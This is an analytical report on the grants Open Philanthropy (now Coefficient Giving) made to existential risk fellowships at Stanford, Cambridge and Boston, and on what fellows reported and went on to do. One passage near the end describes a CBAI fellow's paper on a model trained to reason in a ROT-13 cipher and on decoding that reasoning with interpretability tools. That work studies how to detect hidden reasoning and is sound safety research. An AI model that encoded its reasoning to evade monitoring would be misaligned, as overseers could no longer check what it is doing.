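# What Open Philanthropy's funding of existential risk fellowships at Stanford, Cambridge and Boston produced

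## The three programmes and the grants they received

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded three existential risk fellowships, one at Stanford University, one in Cambridge, England, and one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, next to Boston. Such fellowships are paid programmes, usually eight to ten weeks long, in which a student or early-career researcher works with a mentor on a project about an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

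Coefficient Giving funds the programmes because it sees a shortage of people working on these risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the web page of one of its funds, argues that relatively few people research the risks or work full-time to prevent them, and that the work attracts little money from philanthropy or institutions. The funder prefers the term "global catastrophic risk", which is broader than existential risk and includes, for example, a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Spending meant to increase the number or skill of people working on a problem is called field-building or, in the funder's vocabulary, capacity building.

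### Who runs them

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a group of Stanford faculty and students launched in 2020. Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who together teach the Stanford course "Preventing Human Extinction", planned the activities that SERI's first large grant paid for. Open Philanthropy listed student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and support for faculty among them.

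The English programme began as the research fellowship of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). After 2022 it became a separate body, the Existential Risk Alliance, now called ERA, while CERI carried on as a student group. *Existential Risk Alliance*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes ERA as a network of academics and students, mostly at the University of Cambridge, whose main project was an eight-week summer fellowship.

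The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is a nonprofit founded in 2022. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers or users intend. CBAI runs a summer fellowship and technical bootcamps. Grantable's *Summer Research Fellowship*, an entry in a database of funders and charities, also lists it as the fiscal sponsor of two student groups, the AI Safety Student Team at Harvard (AISST, formerly HAIST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a group with no charitable status of its own, so grants to CBAI may include money for these student groups.

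### How a fellowship is supposed to work

Organisers start by recruiting people who might otherwise spend the summer on an internship or an ordinary job, and offer terms that can compete. For summer 2026, CBAI offered a $10,000 stipend for nine weeks, weekday meals, and free housing for fellows from outside the area, according to the listing *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. Fellows train mostly by doing research under someone who already works in the field. Organisers also try to introduce them to other people in the field, and ERA typically holds more than 30 events during a fellowship. The last step is a job or a research post, and ERA lists "helping our alumni pivot into AI safety careers and research" among its aims.

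A fellow can do well at every stage but the last. Somebody may write a good paper, make friends, and go off to a career in an unrelated field, and in that case the funder has bought a summer's research and not much else. (Some of that research may be worth having. But the grants that state an aim beyond the summer itself mostly talk about people.)

Counting the alumni who do take relevant jobs is not enough either, because some would have taken them without the programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme admits 20 fellows, that 10 of them work on existential risk two years later, and that 7 of those 10 would have done so anyway. The programme's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is then 3 careers. The other 7 reflect a selection effect, because the organisers picked people who were already likely to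 succeed. The better the organisers are at spotting promise, the more impressive the alumni will look, even if the fellowship does nothing for them. The main difficulty in judging any of these programmes is that nobody directly observes which alumni would have taken these jobs anyway.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy published a short web page for each grant. Many of the grants also appear in the *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backers. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reproduces some of the entries with dates. Its page *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists CBAI's bootcamp grants under January 2023. Two of the Stanford grants went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university research groups.

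| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERI | January 2021 | $1,500,000 over two years | Student education about global catastrophic risks, including fellowships | Open Philanthropy |
| SERI, through BERI | March 2021 | $210,000 | Stipends for summer research fellows | Open Philanthropy |
| SERI, through BERI | June 2022 | $400,000 | Summer fellowship matching students with mentors | Open Philanthropy |
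| SERI | After January 2021 | $630,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CERI | March 2022 | $509,543 | Summer research programme for students | Good Ventures |
| ERA | January 2023 | $822,620 (at first $1,014,116) | Student fellowship on existential risks | Good Ventures |
| ERA | January 2024 | $767,585 (at first $1,015,101) | Summer fellowship on risks from advanced AI | Open Philanthropy |
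| ERA | For 2025 | $2,344,072 | Two AI fellowships and a conference on technical AI governance | Open Philanthropy |
| CBAI | January 2023 | $284,629 (two grants) | Machine learning bootcamps; student research programme at Harvard and MIT | Open Philanthropy |
| CBAI | 2023–24 | $143,751 | Office for the MIT group | Open Philanthropy |
| CBAI | 2023–24 | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including the student groups | Open Philanthropy |
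| CBAI | 2023–24 | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students | Open Philanthropy |
| CBAI | After February 2023 | $151,678 | Office for the Harvard group | Open Philanthropy |
| CBAI | August 2023 | $38,220 | Workshop for organisers of university AI groups | Open Philanthropy |
| CBAI | December 2023 | $66,950 | Workshop for organisers | Open Philanthropy |
| CBAI | December 2023 | $612,470 | Running costs and office of the MIT group | Good Ventures |
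| CBAI | 2024 | $78,000 | Workshop for organisers | Open Philanthropy |
| CBAI | October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Running costs of both student groups | Good Ventures |
| CBAI | May 2025 | $140,000 | Conference on artificial general intelligence | Longterm Wiki |
| CBAI | May 2025 | $350,000 | 2025 summer research fellowship | Good Ventures |

At the revised amounts, SERI received $2.74 million, CERI and ERA $4.44 million, and CBAI $3.97 million, for a total of about $11.2 million. Less than half of the total, about $5.4 million, went to grants whose main stated purpose is a research fellowship, and that figure includes the cost of ERA's conference. An unknown part of SERI's $1.5 million should also be counted as fellowship funding.

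The SERI total leaves out support from December 2019, because Open Philanthropy mentions it without giving an amount. It also leaves out $1,008,127 that Good Ventures lists for "SERI MATS" in April 2022. That money also passed through BERI, but it paid for a separate training programme for AI alignment researchers.

### The amounts that changed

Open Philanthropy lowered both of ERA's earlier grants after first publishing them. It originally listed the 2023 grant at £815,760 ($1,014,116). The later version of its grant page gives £661,720 ($822,620) and says the amount "was updated in April 2025", without explaining why. Both versions convert the pound at about $1.24, so the 19% reduction was not due to exchange rates.

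Good Ventures first listed the 2024 grant at $1,015,101, but it later fell by 24% in dollars, to $767,585. In between, Open Philanthropy listed it as both £809,000 and $832,814. Those amounts imply an exchange rate of $1.03 to the pound, compared with $1.25 in the original listing, so it looks as if somebody changed the dollar amount and forgot to change the sterling one.

ERA may have spent less than it budgeted or admitted fewer fellows than planned, but no published evidence supports either explanation. The cuts seem unlikely to have been a verdict on ERA in particular, since other groups' entries changed in the same year. The changes look more like bookkeeping, done in batches and not always completed. In September 2025 the funder updated the amount of a December 2023 grant for CERI's student group. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* lists $50,006 at the top and $31,263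 in the description, without indicating which is newer. In May 2025 the funder changed the amount of a grant to an unrelated group in the same city, again without giving a reason, according to Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub*. The pound and dollar figures in that entry don't match either.

According to the EA Forum entry, CERI had received nearly $750,000 from Open Philanthropy for its fellowship by July 2022, about $240,000 more than the one CERI grant in the table. A later version of the entry put ERA's total at approximately $1.75 million as of December 2023, which adds up only if CERI did receive the extra $240,000. There may have been another award, or the funder may have also reduced the $509,543 grant. In either case, the total given here for ERA may somewhat understate what the funder originally committed.

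### Where CBAI's money went

CBAI's summer research fellowship is named in only one of its grants, the $350,000 of May 2025, which is just under 9% of CBAI's $3.97 million total. About two-thirds of the total, $2.63 million, paid for the offices, running costs and outreach of the Harvard and MIT student groups, and part of the $387,741 grant also supported those groups. Dividing CBAI's total funding by its number of fellows therefore greatly overstates the cost per fellow.

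A sum of this kind can easily count money twice. Open Philanthropy's page for the $387,741 grant, for instance, also carries summaries of three other CBAI awards, and two of the entries cover the MIT group's running costs. CBAI's tax filings offer a check. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc* draws on them to list three sources of grants in 2023 and 2024:

- Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $2,399,420. This is, to the dollar, the sum of four grants in the table: $550,000, $66,950, $612,470 and $1,170,000.
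- Good Ventures Foundation gave $151,678, exactly the amount of the Harvard office grant.
- Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave $975,986. The remaining grants from before 2025 add up to $932,341, which leaves about $44,000 over.

So the large grants were separate payments, and if anything the table is missing a small one. The rows dated "2023–24" are also based on the filings. The exact match in the first item suggests that the community foundation was passing on money Open Philanthropy had recommended rather than acting as an independent supporter.

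That would make CBAI almost wholly dependent on one funder in those years. Grantable lists its 2024 revenue as $2.0 million, up 31% on 2023, which implies about $3.5 million over the two years. The three sources above supplied about the same amount. CBAI did not spend all of it. Its expenses were about $1.1 million in each year, and it held $1.4 million in assets in 2024. The table shows amounts awarded, and actual spending may have come later or been lower.

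### Since May 2025

The two CBAI grants of May 2025 are the latest that can be dated with confidence. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*, a list of the funder's awards that runs to June 2025, has no later grant to any of the three programmes among its newest entries. ERA's $2.3 million grant, the largest single grant in the table, has no published month, but it presumably came before ERA's Technical AI Governance Forum on 16 August 2025. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy still listed only two direct grants to SERI, of $1.5 million and $630,000.

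A grant may exist without appearing in the lists. Coefficient Giving publishes "many" of its grants but makes exceptions where publicity could create safety risks, and new entries can take time to appear. It still invites applications for this sort of work. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice for university staff, describes a Coefficient Giving programme for building capacity to address risks from advanced AI. Grants under that programme average around $300,000, and ERA's 2025 award was nearly eight times that amount.

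Two of the fellowships are still running. CBAI took applications until April 2026 for that summer's programme, and ERA has announced a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge from January 2027. It is less clear whether SERI's fellowship is continuing, because its page still advertised the 2025 programme, which admitted only Stanford students.

### What the grant pages leave out

Open Philanthropy's descriptions of these grants state an amount and a purpose, and often mention earlier support. They don't include results, the number of fellows a grant was meant to fund, the budget behind the amount, or any target by which the funder would later judge the grant. This is partly because Open Philanthropy wrote them to announce awards, before the work had happened. The descriptions are also not independent assessments. Claire Zabel, who investigated the first large SERI grant for Open Philanthropy, reviewed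 the page about it, and SERI's staff also reviewed it before publication.

When Open Philanthropy funded a second SERI summer in 2022, it noted that the grant followed its support of March 2021 but did not say how the first summer had gone. It also did not report earlier results when it renewed ERA's funding. The repeated and growing grants suggest that the funder was satisfied with something, but they don't show whether that was the fellows' research, their later careers or the quality of the applicants. The figures on fellows' experience come mainly from the organisers, beginning with a 2022 survey that used the same questions for fellows at SERI, CERI and CHERI, a Swiss programme.

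## The Stanford programme and the 2022 survey of fellows

SERI ran its first research fellowship in the summer of 2020, and a year later the programme had about 70 participants. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), an organiser who posts as kuhanj recalled that students did nearly all the work of running it. kuhanj estimated that SERI was then hosting a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk and the long-term future, partly because the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, could not run its own internships that year. kuhanj also wrote that SERI inspired the Cambridge initiative.

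In 2022 SERI took fewer people, and most of them worked remotely. CERI and CHERI ran their fellowships rather differently that summer.

| | SERI | CERI | CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 325 | About 650 | About 80 |
| Fellows | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Fellows per 100 applications | 10 | 4 | 26 |
| Length | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Setting | 12 in person, 21 remote | In person, living together in a Cambridge college | Mostly remote, with at least a week and a weekend together |
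| Stipend | $7,500 | £5,600 (about $7,060) | CHF 6,000 (about $6,000) |

CERI was by far the hardest to get into. Its applicants wrote an essay that took about two hours. Two people marked it blind, and an interview followed. SERI asked for short written answers and then held interviews.

### Three questionnaires and many missing answers

Organisers from the three programmes wrote the questions together and gave fellows questionnaires at the start, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one questionnaire and 50 answered the last. Only 25 of those 50 could be matched with a response to the first. Twenty fellows completed all three.

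Some answers were lost because of precautions to protect anonymity. Fellows made up an identifier from personal details and had to reproduce it each time, but some failed to, and another four sets of answers were lost because identifiers clashed. Only the last questionnaire asked which programme a fellow had attended, so anyone who skipped it is missing from every comparison between programmes.

The author had been involved with CERI since September 2021 and disclosed this in the write-up, along with having helped design the application process but not run the fellowship day to day. The author also sorted the free-text answers into categories, so the results on career plans and alternatives depend partly on one person's judgement.

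### What fellows reported

Fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average began near 0.8 and did not measurably rise over the summer. CHERI fellows' estimates started about one standard deviation lower than the others' and changed more. Four of them cut their estimates substantially, but the largest increase also came from a CHERI fellow.

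Fellows' comfort with research also stayed flat. The organisers asked how comfortable fellows would feel doing a research project of at least a year, with a mentor but largely on their own ideas. Many fellows' answers went up a little and a few went down a lot. As a rough control, the organisers asked the same question about entrepreneurial projects, and comfort with those rose more than comfort with research in all three programmes.

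Yet fellows rated their gain in research skill at 5.7 on average, on a scale where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of similar length. They also put learning to do research near the top of what they had found most valuable, along with networking and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs.

One reader pointed out that these answers fit badly together. The survey's author replied with several possible explanations, among them that fellows had become better at research while discovering how hard it is, and that they had not improved much but wanted to think they had. The data can't settle it. The author and the reader agreed that the obvious next step was to ask the mentors. (The 5.7 has a further weakness, which is that some fellows may never have done an academic internship and were comparing the summer with one they had imagined.)

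In the first questionnaire, fellows also said what they would have done without a place. The most common answers were an internship unrelated to existential risk, research or study on their own, nothing related to a career, and a job in effective altruism outside existential risk. The programmes therefore changed what many fellows did that summer, but made less difference to those who would have done similar research alone. Several of that group were thinking of grants connected with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November, so their alternative may have been less secure than they knew.

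### Whether a flat 0.8 means no effect

The 2022 survey of fellows offers some evidence, though weaker than it first seems, that the programmes picked people who were already committed, paid them for a summer and changed them little.

The survey's author suggested a ceiling effect, in which fellows who start at 0.8 have little room to rise. That explains why the average didn't rise dramatically, but not why it didn't rise at all, since it could still have reached 0.85 or 0.9.

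With 25 matched pairs, though, the survey could easily have missed a rise of that size. If the changes in individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.2 (an assumed but plausible figure), the margin of error on the average change would be about 0.08 in either direction, and the survey could not reliably distinguish a true rise of 0.05 from no change. Taken at face value, a rise of 0.05 across 78 fellows is about four extra careers.

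The timing of the first answer is a bigger problem. Fellows gave it after they had been offered a place and knew what the summer would involve, so those who expected the fellowship to improve their chances would already have included that improvement in their estimates. If fellows were good forecasters, their estimates should not have changed on average, however useful the programme was. To measure the effect, the organisers would have needed an estimate from before the admission decision, and ideally later answers from rejected applicants, of whom there were many because the programme received more than 1,000 applications for 78 places.

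Dropout probably makes the programmes look better than they were, because fellows who have lost interest are the most likely to skip a final questionnaire. The effect of self-report is harder to guess. A stated intention of 0.8 may be far too high for people at the start of their careers, but it may also miss real changes, such as a good reference that makes a fellow's existing ambitions easier to achieve. No one can check the forecasts yet, because even a fellow who went straight into a relevant job in autumn 2022 will not complete five years in it until autumn 2027.

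Two organisers gave reasons to think that the choice of fellows strongly affected the result. CHERI's founder replied that the programme had deliberately admitted some applicants who knew less about existential risk, as a high-risk, high-reward bet. They might not have got a similar opportunity elsewhere, so the programme could make more difference to them. Most had heard of it through Swiss university newsletters.

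A similar fellowship at the University of Chicago used its own questionnaire that summer, and its organiser reported a much larger shift. About two-thirds of the Chicago fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk. Those who had not known of the subject came to think it far more important, and many wrote that they now intended to work on it.

The Chicago reply is the best evidence here that a summer programme can change people's plans, but it is an organiser's summary without figures, and almost anybody would feel more familiar with existential risk after a summer of reading about it. Some of CHERI's less committed fellows moved towards the work and others away from it. Learning within eight weeks that the work doesn't suit them may save time, but it isn't what a funder of field-building pays for. Still, the two replies and the survey are consistent. SERI and CERI mostly admitted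 people who had already made up their minds, so there was little left to persuade them of. If the fellowships helped those people, it was probably by making them better at the work or better connected.

### Remote and in-person fellows

The survey found the clearest difference between remote and in-person fellows in the connections they made. By the end of the summer, fully remote fellows had about 4 people in their programme they would feel comfortable asking for a career-related favour, such as an introduction or comments on a draft, compared with about 10 for fellows who had spent all or part of the summer in person. Remote fellows also expected to stay in touch with fewer people (2, compared with about 5) and felt much less part of a community.

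Fellows were not randomly assigned to these groups. Nearly all the CERI respondents were fully in person and nearly all the CHERI respondents were partly in person, so the fully remote group came almost entirely from SERI. Remote fellows may also have had other commitments or less interest in meeting people. But SERI had the largest cohort, so its remote fellows made fewer contacts despite having more colleagues to meet. A gap of 4 to 10 is hard to explain by selection alone.

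Fellows who were together for only part of the summer did about as well as those who were together for all of it. CHERI's organisers had set out to test this, and the result is moderate evidence that a week or two in the same place provides most of the social benefit. The survey measured whether fellows felt able to ask for favours, not whether they found jobs, and it did not follow them beyond the summer.

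SERI now requires fellows to be on campus full-time. Stanford University's summer 2026 listing, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*, offers $8,000 for ten weeks to Stanford students only. The fellowship was still recruiting for that summer. Applications closed in March 2026, and the system showed 164 of them as active. It is unknown whether the survey had anything to do with these changes.

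In 2022 SERI advertised on the EA Forum and at effective altruism conferences in London and Boston. A programme that recruits from one campus is more like the Chicago fellowship and may well attract more newcomers than SERI did then, so the figure of 0.8 is a poor guide to SERI's present fellows.

### What is known of SERI's alumni

There appears to be no systematic public record of what SERI's fellows went on to do. The menu on the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* page lists fellowship archives only for 2020 and 2021. The 2021 archive, *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship*, lists nine project titles, including a model of a bird flu outbreak in humans and a study of self-enforcing treaties in technology races. It gives no names, and nine projects is a small part of a 70-person programme. kuhanj counted about ten people at Stanford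 who had gone from knowing little about effective altruism to being very committed to a career guided by it, but that count covered all of the student group's work and recorded only intentions.

A few people can be traced. Lennart Heim wrote *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a series of posts on the role of computing power in AI, as part of SERI and with two outside mentors. By 2024 Heim was at the Centre for the Governance of AI and a corresponding author of Sastry and Heim (2024), a many-author paper on governing AI through control of computing power. Open Philanthropy presumably had this sort of career in mind. But Heim is easy to find because of these publications, and nothing in the record shows what would have happened without SERI. The EA Forum lists other posts from 2021 under SERI's name, on subjects such as nuclear espionage and pandemic preparedness. Tracing the people who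 wrote them would add more names, but the sample would lean heavily towards people who had done well.

Founders Pledge, which recommended SERI to donors in about 2021, had warned that the initiative's impact would be slow, diffuse and difficult to measure. An undergraduate might take many years to reach an influential position, and SERI would be one of many influences along the way. This is a fair reason for the lack of impressive results by now, but not really for the lack of a list, since a short e-mail to former fellows once a year would have produced one.

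### MATS, a by-product with its own funding

Much better career figures exist for ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), a different programme that began under the name of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). SERI ran a trial of MATS in late 2021, with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. The organisers recruited participants from an AI safety reading course run from Cambridge. For six weeks they paid participants to study for ten hours a week and to rewrite and expand a piece of existing research. Hubinger then chose who would go on to two months of original work.

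Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, who ran the first round of MATS, had both worked on SERI's earlier programmes, including its summer research, according to the ARM Fund, which helped to pay for the second round. kuhanj credits an "Oliver", presumably Zhang, with running much of the 70-person programme in 2021. So the summer fellowship may have helped to produce MATS by giving its founders practice. That would be a real benefit, but nobody can measure it.

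MATS published an early report on its alumni in 2024. Of the alumni of its first four rounds, 46% (72 people) replied. MATS found that 78% of those who replied were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research. "Independent" can describe both a researcher with a good grant and somebody between jobs. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were in the field, the overall share would be about 36%, so the true figure is presumably between 36% and 78%.

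MATS was more cautious about its later analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, warning of a strong bias towards engaged alumni and advising readers to treat the results as an upper bound. The results are also hard to use because the table puts between 83% and 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. In one cohort, 94% are at AI safety organisations and 100% are at frontier labs (the companies building the most advanced AI), so either the categories overlap or the coding contains a mistake.

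In 2026, MATS's home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, reported that the programme had trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021 and that 80% of alumni were in the field. In a mid-2026 announcement, MATS applied the 80% figure only to people who had graduated before 2025, and added that 10% of that group had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. Neither page gives a response rate.

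None of these careers should count as results of the fellowship grants, because Open Philanthropy paid for MATS separately from the start:

- The first round received $195,000 and the second about $1 million.
- The third received about $3.6 million, in awards of $2,047,268 and $1,538,000 to two different organisations.
- The fourth received $428,942, plus a separate grant to one of the same organisations.
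- A further $2,641,368 followed in November 2023, by which time the grant description no longer mentioned SERI.

That is at least $7.9 million by the end of 2023, nearly three times everything Open Philanthropy is known to have given SERI itself and about 13 times the two grants specifically for its summer fellows. MATS also had its own mentors, admissions process and base in Berkeley, and it is now an independent charity that is moving to three cohorts a year. Adding its alumni to SERI's would make the summer fellowship look extremely cheap, mainly because most of the cost would be left out.

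## What became of fellows at ERA and CBAI

In the summer of 2023, ERA's staff guessed that roughly 80% of past fellows were still doing work relevant to existential risk and that roughly 60% were doing direct research. They based this on some personal contact and "rough googling". The guess appeared in ERA's theory of change, a document explaining how the fellowship was meant to work. In it, staff also rated their confidence in eight assumptions behind the fellowship. The only one they marked "low" was that fellows would stay in existential risk research afterwards.

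Most of the alumni were still studying, and "relevant work" included community-building, so a student who helped run a discussion group could presumably count. The group was also small, since only two cohorts had finished by then and the second had 24 fellows.

ERA's staff wanted fellows to find out whether the work suited them, so a fellow who left the field could also count as a success. They asked readers whether anyone could reliably tell "genuine success" from "simply rationalising all positive outcomes". One way is to decide in advance how many departures would count as failure. The document described failures, such as fellows leaving because the programme had put them off, but set no thresholds. Staff said they had stricter internal targets and would describe them in a later post.

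Later that year ERA said it "might publish" an in-house impact evaluation. If it did, the evaluation is not on the obvious web page, ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, which contains only testimonials and a list of names.

### What the 2023 fellows thought of it

ERA chose 31 fellows from more than 600 applicants in 2023, according to Trinity College's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023). At the end, fellows rated their gain in knowledge at 8.4 out of 10 on average, the events at 7.7 and their gain in research skills at 7.1. ERA published these averages without saying how many fellows had answered. (Its write-up also speaks of 24 researchers, not 31, and doesn't explain the difference.)

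The fellows thought they had learned more about existential risk than about how to do research. The gap between these scores is more informative than their level, because people tend to rate a paid summer in Cambridge generously. ERA's staff agreed with the fellows. They thought they had taught research methods "rather unsuccessfully", partly because someone working on the mathematics of AI agents needs different methods from someone studying treaties.

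There were 34 talks and discussions in eight weeks, but they were often arranged at the last minute. One fellow gave them 9 for quality and 2 for organisation. Most of the planned networking events with outside researchers didn't happen, because August is a bad month for them. Many fellows said the best part was the other fellows, much as the 2022 cohort had.

Some of the 2023 fellows had never engaged with existential risk before, and they seemed to get the most out of the two-day introduction. For them the programme was partly a course, and the 8.4 suggests it was a good one, but it is weaker evidence that ERA was producing researchers.

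### Six alumni and a list of 27

ERA profiled six former fellows in 2023. Three of them are on its present alumni page.

| Fellow | Project | In late 2023 | On the present alumni page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Dennis | The UN's role in governing AI | Looking for posts at the UN and in the US government | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then Microsoft |
| Catherine Brewer | State surveillance using AI | Final-year student at Oxford | Coefficient Giving |
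| Iyngkarran Kumar | Cyber attacks by advanced AI | About to start as a research assistant on AI forecasting | GovAI |
| Charlie | Whether protests could slow AI | Writing up the research | Absent |
| Sarah | Nuclear risk | Data scientist at the European Commission | Absent |
| Ximena | Ideas from disaster studies | Finishing a master's degree | Absent |

The three fellows missing from the page may still be in the field. The page covers only alumni working on risks from frontier AI, while Sarah was working on early warning of armed conflict and Ximena hoped to work on catastrophic climate risk. Charlie's case is less clear, because Charlie told ERA that a long-term future in the area was uncertain.

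Two of the six commented on what would have happened without the fellowship. Staff from two other organisations had approached Sarah about a joint project on nuclear risk, which Sarah thought very unlikely to have happened otherwise. Kumar wrote that it was "highly likely that I would not be working in my current position". But before the fellowship, Kumar had spent most of two years reading about AI risk, run a reading group on it and written a dissertation on the inner workings of neural networks. The fellowship may well have led to that job, but it is much less likely to explain Kumar's choice of field.

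Kumar's sentence is one of twelve testimonials on the alumni page, above a list that places Kumar at GovAI, but the "current position" it mentions is the earlier job at the Transformative Futures Institute. At least four of the testimonials date from 2023, and two of those had already appeared in Trinity College's article about that summer's programme, which was too early for the fellows quoted to know what would come of it. A 2025 fellow is more specific, crediting ERA with a "big counterfactual impact" on both *Deep Ignorance*, a paper about filtering dangerous material out of AI training data, and its promotion. Advice from ERA's staff, speakers and other fellows persuaded this fellow to focus on getting the work in front of people at the leading AI companies.

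The list has 27 former fellows on it. Four are at GovAI, three at the UK AI Security Institute, two at the RAND Corporation, and most of the others at similar research groups and think tanks. This is decent evidence that former fellows can get the kind of jobs the funder had in mind, and that a fair number have.

The list is weak evidence of how often that happens. ERA has had more than 200 fellows, so the list covers about 13% of them at most. The true share could be far higher, because ERA presents the names as "some of our alumni" and many recent fellows have barely had time to find a job. If the old estimate of 80% still held, there would be about 160 people to list. The list is also not entirely up to date, since it gives Dennis's employer as GovAI while the profile above it gives Microsoft.

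Two of the 27, Oscar Delaney and Moritz von Knebel, also worked for ERA as research managers, so they got much more from it than one summer. Brewer's job at Coefficient Giving is plainly relevant, but when a funder hires someone from a programme it pays for, that mostly shows that the funder and the programme's organisers like the same sort of person.

### ERA's turn to AI

For its first three summers the fellowship took projects on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI, but in 2024 it narrowed to AI. When Open Philanthropy made its grant in January 2024, it already described the fellowship as being on risks from advanced AI. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy or ERA first proposed the change.

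A former ERA research manager asked on the EA Forum why AI had replaced everything else. ERA replied that Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers and several institutes nearby. It gave more weight to the success of its alumni, especially those who had worked on AI, and said that four of the six people it had profiled were still doing AI safety projects.

This is a poor use of the six profiles, because ERA picked them itself and warned that they were neither a representative sample nor proof of impact. They also show no shift towards AI. Four of the six had worked on AI as fellows, and all four carried on with it. The two who had worked on other risks were still in or near their subjects.

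The former manager objected instead that the AI fellows had been more senior on average, and some had already worked for several years. There had also been more of them, and AI jobs had multiplied while jobs in nuclear or climate risk had not. Any of these differences would make the AI alumni look more successful even if the fellowship had helped every group equally.

A second former manager, who had overseen the climate projects, pointed out that there had only ever been seven climate fellows, five of them the previous summer. The manager also suspected that ERA had made less difference to the AI fellows, who might have entered the field anyway, and knew of a few rejected applicants who had done something like that. Fellows in other areas often arrived with less interest in existential risk, so there was more for ERA to change. Even so, the manager narrowly sided with ERA, because a junior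 person can find a relevant job far more easily in AI than in the other areas.

That argument is better than ERA's own, and it doesn't depend on what the alumni did. The remark about rejected applicants deserved a follow-up, since ERA turned away more than 560 people in 2023 alone.

ERA has grown quickly since. Its recruitment page, *Careers*, describes a move from one annual fellowship in 2025 to more than five programmes a year, including a residency in AI security and a fellowship on AI and biosecurity. The latter brings biology back into ERA's programmes, now combined with AI. In 2026 ERA had a winter cohort as well as a summer one, and it now has 16 research managers.

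The fellows have changed too. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* profiles 24 people. Several are undergraduates, but others include a person who spent a decade at Google, another who spent nearly a decade at the UN Development Programme, and a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office. At least seven of the 24 had already been through another programme in AI safety or policy, which will make ERA's effect on their careers even harder to isolate.

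### The Harvard and MIT groups before most of the grants

The earliest results connected with CBAI come from the two student groups it supports, HAIST and MAIA. Their *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* covers autumn 2022, before the first of CBAI's listed grants.

Over about three months, the groups grew from some 15 students reading papers together into two large organisations. More than 230 people applied for an introductory course on AI safety, about 130 enrolled in its 13 weekly reading groups, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote. Losing more than half may be normal for an unpaid course that competes with coursework, but the organisers were unhappy about MIT, where dropout was significantly higher. They suspected that the later start and the lack of an office contributed, and wondered whether MIT students disliked reading groups. They had also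 put the most popular material, on how researchers look inside neural networks, in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left. A course on AI governance kept 14 of its 15 participants.

The groups also matched 20 students with research mentors. This programme started in late October, and most of the students did little research that term. One organiser guessed that there were six to ten projects, nearly all by people who had never done research, and thought they mostly got practice from it.

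Two retreats drew 85 people in total. Several said afterwards that they were much more likely to pursue a career in AI alignment or a related field, but the organisers didn't count them or report what they did later.

Open Philanthropy then paid for, among other things, the office that MIT had lacked, so the autumn of 2022 is best treated as a baseline. Attendance figures from 2023 or 2024 would show whether the office helped, but neither group seems to have published any.

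### CBAI's first summer fellows

CBAI ran its first summer research fellowship in 2025, with room for up to 15 people. Its statements about the results come from two advertisements, one for staff and one for the next round of fellows, and are slightly inconsistent.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's job advertisement *Research Manager, AI Safety* lists a spotlight paper at a NeurIPS workshop and papers accepted at ICLR, both main machine learning conferences. It also lists fellows who had joined Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

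Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's advertisement for fellows, *Apply now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*, describes the workshop paper as acceptance "into NeurIPS and ICLR". Workshops are generally much easier to get into than the conference itself, so a reader could easily think too highly of the result. The advertisement lists hires at Goodfire and Constellation, a research centre, but does not mention Redwood. It also says that fellows set up a research group and presented reports to policymakers in Washington.

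Neither advertisement names a fellow or a paper, but the workshop paper can be traced. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) asked whether people could still follow a model's reasoning if the model wrote it in a cipher. They trained an open model to reason in ROT-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, while still answering in English. They then used a technique called the logit lens to convert the model's internal activity partway through its calculations into the words it most resembled. In the later-middle layers, the English words were often legible. A second, small model turned these fragments into readable paragraphs, recovering much of the reasoning without anyone telling the system which cipher was in use.

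Fang and Marks caution that ROT-13 is very simple and that they taught it to a model that already reasoned in English, so the model may still have been reasoning in English internally. A model that developed its own code during training could be harder to read. Still, this is sensible safety research. According to a footnote, Ching Fang did the work as a CBAI fellow.

Fang is also the only hire who can be identified. Goodfire hired Fang as a research fellow in September 2025 and as a full-time scientist that November. So Fang accounts for two of the successes on CBAI's short list, the spotlight paper and the Goodfire job. The ICLR papers and the Redwood hire have not been traced.

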